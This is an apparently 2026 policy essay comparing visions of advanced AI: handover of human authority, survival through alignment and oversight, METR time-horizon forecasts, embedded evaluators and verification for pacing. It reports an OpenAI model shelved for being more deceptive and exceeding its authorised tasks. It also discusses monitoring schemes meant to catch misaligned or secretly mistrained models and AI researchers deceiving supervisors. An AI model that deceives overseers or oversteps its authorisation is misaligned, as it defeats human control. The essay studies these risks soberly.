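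Whether OpenAI would accept a halt that lasts for decades depends on which of its commitments it would give up. Its forecast of abundance in the 2030s is incompatible with such a halt. But its November proposal says that companies should stop at each threshold until their safeguards are good enough, which would mean an indefinite halt if that never happened.

### Open research or guarded secrets

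The argument about openness peaked in late July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called on 27 July for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build open-weight models, but not a blanket ban on those models. A day later, Zuckerberg argued that making personal superintelligence widely available would protect against a future run by a few companies and governments. Altman tried to support both positions.

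Much of the disagreement disappears when weights and research are considered separately. Plan A publishes training methods but keeps weights private, so it is compatible with Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private. Buterin's wish to spread capabilities still conflicts with Aguirre's restrictions if both apply to the same powerful model.

The visions conflict more sharply over research methods. Plan A would let everyone read the training logs so that others can catch up, Amodei wants to make catching up harder, and Scher and colleagues would outlaw much of the research that the logs describe. Publication can't be reversed, so people who are unsure which side is right have a reason to start with secrecy, as long as it has an end date and outsiders can still check for danger.

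### A lead or parity

The American plan and Plan A conflict if both apply to the same years, because the American plan seeks lasting dominance and Plan A lets rivals catch up. They could apply in sequence if an American government used its lead to obtain a good agreement and then gave the lead up, which is roughly what happens in Plan A's story. But the White House wants the lead to last indefinitely, which rules out trading it away.

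Not everyone at the companies accepts that AI is a race. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejects the idea in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026). But a country that doesn't want to race still has to respond to one that does, so this conflict depends more on what governments believe about each other than on the technology.

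### Many systems or few

"Many systems" can mean many users, many owners or many designs. OpenAI's personal AGI would have billions of users but only a handful of owners. That would give people the access Altman wants, but it wouldn't disperse power as Buterin wants. Ammann and Buterin both need many owners, or at least several, so that no single owner can dominate. Kokotajlo worries about too few designs, because a thousand companies that train their models in the same way may all make the same mistake.

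According to the survey, this disagreement comes from what people fear. Those who mainly fear misuse, such as a homemade pandemic, tend to accept more concentrated power. Those who fear permanent rule by one group prefer to spread power and put up with some chaos. The balance between attack and defence affects both positions. Many independent owners can coexist if defence is easy, but someone may have to watch all of them if attack is easy. Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and trials of air filters, pathogen detectors and verified software could help settle it.

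### Who has the last word

In October 2026 Ball told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball said he despised this consensus, and argued that someone who held it five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do now, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. His argument is good on how quickly AI will replace people but weaker on whether it eventually will. He conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

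OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own. The same month, in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo described a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

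On 25 November the argument reached Anthropic by name. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), Madison Mills of Axios reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She listed several of Amodei's past remarks:

- In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", he said in February, "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
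- Fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first.
- AI systems may one day lead research teams and give people orders.
- In one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

Mills also reported that he expects people will in many cases want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that he has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

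Rival executives had already taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Wang, at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a *New York Times* conference, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished governing society, which he would not give to AI, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without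 doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its story.

Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from his writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay, so her estimate is weak evidence.

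In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements. That seems right for most of the remarks on Mills's list, which concern tasks. Distributing a whole society's resources is harder to classify, because an AI that decides what everyone receives has much of a government's power, even if it works from human values. Amodei suggested this in 2024 as one possibility among several, so the remark doesn't prove that he wants it, but his distinction between tasks and government doesn't settle which of the two it is.

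By the strict test, Amodei and Altman don't conflict here. Both sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised, and both say that people must keep control. Whether people keep control depends less on the size of the task they hand over than on whether they can take it back. A legislature that lets AI run air traffic control keeps its authority if it can return the job to human controllers next year, but loses it in practice if nobody remembers how to do the job. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

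Plan A conflicts with what Altman, Wang and Amodei say, because it gives an AI control of nuclear missiles around 2040, and politicians could hardly take that control back. Plan A does at least describe this step openly and set conditions for it.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no worked-out alternative to a handover, and that every plan he knows of for avoiding one is at least as doomed, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak to use aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. It would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The companies have therefore told voters which outcome they oppose, but not how to avoid it.

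### What each vision stakes survival on

People could also keep final control by never building a system able to take it from them. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity might survive AI into four types. Extremely powerful AI may never be built, either because science never produces it (technical plateau) or because humanity bans it (cultural plateau). If it is built, people survive either because the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable those whose goals would (oversight). The table shows which of these each vision mostly relies on.

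| Way to survive | Visions that depend on it most | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | None | AI has kept improving, and many human-level systems could be dangerous without superintelligence |
| Ban | Halt and tool AI; viatopia and Plan A for a time | Each country gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and gradual change; Plan A after its handover | AI systems and people may compete for resources and control |
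| Oversight | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, defensive technology and both governments; Plan A before its handover | Every safeguard fails sometimes, and small risks add up |

The last challenge is easy to underestimate, because a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year would leave humanity only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues also expect periods in which safeguards lag behind new abilities, even if AI helps to improve safety. And if a system proves safe, its developers will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

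The paper treats the four as layers, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. Chances between 5% and 25% per layer give a risk of 32% to 81% (the paper's lower figure is 24%, which appears to be a slip).

By this arithmetic, visions that keep a fallback are less risky. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, a plan that relies on alignment alone has a 50% risk, and adding a layer of oversight halves that to 25%. Plan A has containment, monitoring and the ability to destroy chips before its handover, but afterwards it depends almost entirely on alignment. Meta's vision also has little to fall back on, since the billions of people who direct personal systems can't easily oversee one another, and Zuckerberg proposes no ban.

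The layers can also interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safeguard that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans stronger systems, and in 2040 one of them bypasses the safeguard and kills everyone. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents, or near misses, to win support for it. This would favour making companies pay for harm afterwards, as Aguirre proposes, over requiring a licence beforehand. The argument is uncomfortable because a licence might prevent the accident, but people can prepare a law to pass after an accident without allowing one to happen.

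The philosophers' paper quotes an old interview in which Amodei said there was no "clear and present danger" yet. By September 2026, he was citing OpenAI's swarm of agents as a reason to slow down. The swarm incident led to calls for pacing and some voluntary commitments but no ban, which is roughly what the philosophers would expect from a small accident.

Their definition of survival is weaker than most of the visions' end states. It rules out extinction, near-extinction and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. It allows AI to govern the world as long as people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, an outcome that Altman and Amodei would both call a failure.

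### Five kinds of good future, and the part in between

The survey groups positive visions into five clusters, which it treats as ingredients that people can combine.

| Cluster | What makes the future good | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Wealth and easier bargaining make cooperation pay better than conflict | Gradual change |
| Liberal pluralism | Nobody can impose an ideal on others, and everyone can leave | Defensive technology |
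| Waypoint futures | Society keeps its options open until it knows more | Viatopia |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe in a deal with its AI successors | None |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want after careful reflection, and acts on it | None |

People could trust an AI to keep a cosmic bargain only if they could tell what it was thinking, and in that case they could probably build an aligned AI instead. Preference extrapolation is closer to the cases than it looks, because Amodei's imagined economy, where AI systems reward people according to something derived from human values, would need a version of it. The company and government plans mostly describe economic growth and cures for disease, which the five clusters take for granted.

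The survey's main criticism is that most visions describe a stable future but skip the transition years, when AI is improving fast, institutions are incomplete and it is undecided who will hold power. People who expect abundance later may still compete for advantage before it arrives.

This criticism is too harsh in one way for the cases here. Amodei devoted his January 2026 essay to this "rite of passage" and has since proposed an order of steps. Plan A goes year by year, Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, and MacAskill describes a pause and a convention. The visions in the survey are more philosophical, which partly explains the difference.

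The criticism holds in another way. Across the 13 visions, at least 21 necessary conditions have no usable threshold or plan. Eleven of them are tests, figures or definitions, such as how large a lead is enough or when a system has become too dangerous. Eight are rules about who decides or who can make others comply. Only two concern how to share the gains. The visions describe the first steps and the destination, but they often leave out how to tell when to take the next step.

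### Gaps common to nearly all of them

Ball said at Harvard that people lack "a positive vision for our institutional future". On its blog, which opened with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), his team asks how to restructure free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. Amodei's answer is legitimate democratic processes. Lovely (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the attempt to build AGI, and that people wouldn't if they had the chance. Amodei has asked for laws, but a law about how to build AGI safely wouldn't let voters decide whether to build it, and none of the companies proposes to ask them.

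Even a perfect American vote would leave out most of the world. About 79% of the world's 8.2 billion people live outside the United States and China. Plan A offers these people a share of the wealth, China offers them AI and a seat in a new organisation, and MacAskill would invite their governments to a convention. Only the convention would give them a say in the terms, and MacAskill describes it as an example.

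The visions offer more to people without work, but mainly money. Five include some form of income. Zuckerberg rejects a future in which everyone lives on handouts, but he doesn't explain what would replace wages if his hope fails. According to the survey, most visions don't settle whether people would still make the important decisions, live as protected beneficiaries of smarter systems, or be replaced by something else. People could receive an income in any of these three cases.

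Most visions also avoid the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, though the answer could change which futures count as good. Plan A puts a billion AI systems to work as researchers in guarded data centres, and Suleyman wants AI to remain subordinate permanently. If such systems can suffer, both plans may involve a great wrong. If they also deserved votes, Plan A's AI researchers would outnumber the American population about three to one. MacAskill does put the rights of AI systems on his convention's agenda. Cappelen and colleagues add a practical reason to consider those rights, since AI systems may be more willing to live in peace with people who treat them as partners.

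Finally, hardly anyone says when to stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field because they don't think they can slow down safely on their own. Pachocki wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how much is at stake. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help create the means for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei and Suleyman have both promised to stop if their systems become too dangerous, and OpenAI wants a threshold that depends on whether people can still monitor its models. Even if they agree on nothing else about the future, the three companies could now publish a shared test for when to stop, such as whether outside evaluators can catch a model that its developer has secretly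 trained to misbehave.

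## Whether present strategies lead towards the milestones

By December 2026, AI was reaching the capability milestones in these visions early, while most of the safeguards and agreements that should come first were late or missing. In the table, "towards" means that the latest movement brings a milestone closer, though it may still arrive too late. "Unmeasured" means that no published figure shows whether the milestone is getting closer or further away.

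| Milestone | Latest value | Direction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does long research tasks alone | Completes software tasks of up to 27 hours half the time | Doubling about every 3.6 months | Towards |
| AI solves a famous open problem | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Complete | Towards; met |
| Limits take effect before AI research is automated | No binding limit | Expected date of automation at least a year earlier | Away |
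| Companies hold back unsafe models | One release shelved in September | Too few cases for a trend | Towards |
| Outside evaluators work in every frontier company | Two companies | Up since October | Towards |
| Companies can control superintelligence | Failing marks from independent experts | Capability still rising | Away |
| The United States and China limit AI | A dialogue and an incident hotline | First steps | Towards |
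| Each can check that the other complies | Barely 50 specialists, no mature technology | No earlier count | Unmeasured |
| Most diseases have cures | A few AI-assisted drugs in later trials | More candidates | Towards |
| The economy grows much faster | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year | Low end of its two-year range | Unmeasured for AI |
| Workers share the gains | 49.6% of US income goes to employees | Falling | Away |
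| Everyone can use advanced AI | Best downloadable model three months behind | Prices falling fast | Towards |
| No small group controls the technology | Founders hold 50.1% of most votes at Anthropic | Now part of its public share structure | Away |
| Voters decide the pace | 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast | No vote on the question | Unmeasured |

### How much work AI can do alone

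METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, AI will complete two-week (80-hour) software projects, one of Sarma and colleagues' triggers, by about May 2027.

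The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the present rate of growth, though, an error of that size shifts a forecast by only about four months.

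Another problem is that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this can't explain the growth since then.

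A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also compares the AI with somebody new to a project, such as a freelancer, who would often be slower than an experienced employee.

In September, for example, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the definition doesn't include a success rate. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks delegated to them. According to Udinmwen's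 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents do well at checking training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). OpenAI has met its goal, but researchers can't yet rely on the intern to complete an afternoon's work unsupervised.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks figures like these refute the popular forecasts. He uses a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores puts this at 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

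Those ratios exaggerate the gap between METR's measurements and real work, because METR didn't measure the 26.7-hour figure. METR's own estimate is 27 hours at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of nearly three hours, so the gap is about ninefold. At METR's rate of doubling, real work would be about a year behind the benchmark. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the delay will be much longer than a year. Naam's critics point out that some of the tasks employees delegate may be impossible, but this is unlikely to explain the slow growth unless employees have started delegating more impossible tasks.

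AI is also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, although they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. That work includes choosing a research direction, which an automated researcher has to do well.

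Mathematics is different because a computer can check the answer. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. This part of the capability milestone is complete, but it is little help in predicting when AI will cure Alzheimer's, since no computer can confirm in a day that a drug works.

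### Whether a deal in 2029 would come too late

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had hardly changed as of August 2026. By November, the forecasts had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. With this level of AI, a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

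Their main reason was an investigation inside Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress about 1.7-fold (2^0.8). Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

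Forecasts of the date, made using several methods, range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own work. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the forecasts will be wrong. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the acceleration is much easier to see when the data include internal models, which outsiders can't test.

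Automating AI research also needn't lead straight to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, this increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but the second could still weaken later because researchers also need chips for experiments. He therefore expects automation much sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

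The new forecast brings many deadlines forward. MacAskill's expert panel, the auditors' first findings and talks on a halt were all due by the end of 2027 under Kokotajlo's old estimate. If automation comes a year earlier, they are due by the end of 2026. None of the three is in place yet.

Plan A's deal, signed around 2029, would then come more than a year after the event it is meant to prevent. It could still limit what happened next, particularly if superintelligence needs far more chips, but it would be harder to enforce. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A hidden data centre is also more dangerous if AI can do the research there. They now want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. If Naam is right about real work, 2029 may be early enough, but a government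 that waits to find out will learn the answer too late to act on it.

### What companies will hold back, and what outsiders may publish

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is the best example so far of a "safety first" milestone in practice, because the company gave up a planned release over test results.

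The company gave up fairly little by cancelling the release, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. One case is also too little evidence to judge how strict the standard is, or how many weaker models would have failed it. And a company that cancels a release can still use the model internally.

Outside evaluators could check internal use. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a particular scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two frontier companies now have embedded evaluators, and the Accord's outside auditors are due by 31 December. Auditors with less access would only partly meet Amodei's milestone.

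In its report on Anthropic, METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who wants progress to slow down.

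However, the public can't read the report's best evidence, and neither could a forecasting group that moved its dates by a year because of the report. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who fully trusts METR would want to see it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. That seems the right solution, since a legislature or regulator can read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

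The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a broader independent assessment. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of six areas, but the industry failed on existential safety. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports the same verdict. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions isn't neutral. The index came out in July, before OpenAI shelved its model and evaluators moved into either company. Those changes might raise a future grade, but they wouldn't by themselves show that anyone can control a superintelligence.

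A high rank is also weak evidence of how customers use a model. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. According to Krishan, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and argued that even such a use wouldn't violate the company's red lines because a person made the final decision. That is a very low standard for human control. A developer that doesn't know what its system contributed to a decision can't tell whether the person was really in control.

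### What an agreement between states still lacks

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter in which AI company employees asked the US government for the means to slow down, has more than 1,300 signatures by IFP's count. IFP divides the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and an option to pace it is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first claim but thinks the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. The letter matters because its signatories know the technology well, but it can't slow AI development by itself.

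IFP proposes a more precise definition of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, defences, or making existing AI more useful. Overall progress could still be faster than it is today.

The 23 recommendations that follow are a good list of what such a policy still needs.

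| Area | Recommendations | What they would add |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Company data on automated research, and a law on risk management, incidents and whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal AI testing centre; clear roles for agencies; better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines, with thresholds, for rapid gains in capability |
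| Verification | 6 | A consortium, testbeds, prizes, a fully verifiable data centre, research programmes, and ways to monitor compute without the other side's help |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger cyber and biological defences |
| American lead | 7 | Tighter chip controls, better protection for models, and more electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China, and shared work by national AI institutes |

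Some items on the list have at least reached Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July but not yet law, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. It would also require regular confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use. These provisions would fill the gap that Hassabis's 30-day reviews and the June executive order leave.

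Verification is furthest behind. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without revealing everything else. The chips could securely report facts about the code they run. Inspectors could repeat a small sample of the computations, or an AI that both sides trust could examine confidential systems. Power meters could help show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. None of these technologies is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them, and no organisation is responsible for getting them ready.

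Fist and colleagues warn that without better verification, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. This makes sense because inspectors can recognise an idle data centre much more easily than one doing only the permitted kind of research. Alexander allows one to two years for Plan A's equipment. If a properly funded team started in January 2027 and took that long, it would finish in 2028 or early 2029, after the date when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate the research.

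Diplomacy has moved a little further. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI and, since November, an agreement on the incident hotline. The hotline could keep either country from mistaking a rogue AI for an attack, but it doesn't oblige them to limit anything. IFP wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines and prepare for verification. Yet it makes seven recommendations for extending America's lead and only two for cooperation. It argues that the lead would give the United States more time and leverage, but Chinese negotiators will also notice that imbalance.

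### Cures, incomes and control

AI-discovered drugs are progressing, but there are few of them. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials at the end of 2023. Ten had completed the second of the usual three phases, and four of those succeeded, close to the industry's normal rate. If approval stays as slow as it is now, curing about 50 of 100 major diseases by 2036 would require 700 candidates in the pipeline by mid-2028.

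In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in two late-stage trials. Its discoverers used software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so people disagree about whether AI discovered it. Rentosertib is a clearer example, because AI both found its target and designed the molecule. But by the end of 2025 the main evidence for it was a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Neither drug shows that AI can cure a disease people couldn't already treat, because psoriasis has several good treatments and rentosertib is meant to slow or reverse a lung disease.

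The economic data show even less. American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, and would double output per hour in 33 years. The more modest reading of Hassabis's forecast requires growth of 27% a year. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Companies may need several years to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity, so slow growth now doesn't rule out later gains. If productivity did suddenly rise, the figure alone wouldn't show that AI was responsible.

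Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year in which their share is below half since records began in 1929. One percentage point of that income is worth roughly $320 billion a year, or more than $900 for each American. The decline runs counter to every vision that promises to share the gains, but AI may not be the cause. Labor's share was falling for decades before chatbots existed, for reasons economists still dispute. The measure also leaves out what workers earn from stocks and pensions, so it may understate how well off someone is if their pension fund owns Nvidia, though it doesn't for people without savings.

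Access is improving much faster. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. This brings closer the wide access that Zuckerberg and Altman want, but it makes Amodei's plan harder. If America's lead over China were also three months, it would have to be four to eight times as long to allow one or two years for safety. The real lead is probably longer, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

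Cheap access doesn't give people control, as Anthropic's share sale shows. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial sale on record. Investors got about 5% of the company and almost no influence. According to Fortune's account of the filing, a trust elects most of the board, and a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

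The structure might help Anthropic delay a dangerous model when shareholders would rather sell it, but this safeguard depends on seven people. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote, so the donations wouldn't spread the power.

Most Americans would like AI development to go more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The polls don't show what people would give up for a slowdown, such as cheaper services or an earlier cure, or whether AI would decide their vote. Plan A depends on AI being the main issue in the 2028 election. American opinion also can't be taken to represent opinion worldwide. Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited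 about AI than people in Europe and North America.

### What competition delivers and what it defeats

A supporter of competition can point out that prices fell without anyone having to plan it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Companies cut prices and released stronger models because customers would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A cautious monopoly would have had much less reason to do either, and it would have concentrated more power.

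Companies can also compete to look trustworthy. OpenAI brought in evaluators a month after Anthropic did. Naam credits OpenAI with setting a new standard for data on how well its agents work, says Google is starting to follow, and wants Anthropic to join a "race to the top" on transparency. This is encouraging, but the White House was also asking the companies for outside checks that autumn, so competition wasn't the only pressure on them.

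The opposing case begins with competition, which makes it hard for companies to wait. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that stops for 90 days while its rivals continue will have a horizon more than 40% shorter than theirs. Few companies can accept that repeatedly. IFP warns that competitive pressure could lead them to spend more on capabilities and less on monitoring and control. Although competition makes AI cheap, Anthropic also cites it as the reason for the redactions, which hide some of the best evidence about how dangerous AI is.

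Anthropic's share sale may add to the pressure. Its founders can outvote the new shareholders, but the company still needs investors' money to buy chips. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the risks Anthropic is taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates.

Both cases are convincing because they concern different milestones. Customers notice at once if a model is expensive or performs poorly, so competition improves price and quality. They can't see whether the AI researchers inside a company are trying to deceive their supervisors, and most of the people harmed by a disaster wouldn't be that company's customers. Competition therefore gives companies little reason to prevent this kind of harm unless a law makes them pay for it or stops them before they cause it.

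Governments could let companies compete for customers while limiting their most dangerous internal research. IFP's version of pacing does this, and so does Kokotajlo's 20% limit on compute for research and training. Such a limit might make AI cheaper for the public at first, because more chips would be available to serve customers. To enforce it, regulators would need to know how each company divides its compute between research and serving customers. Companies could start reporting this now.
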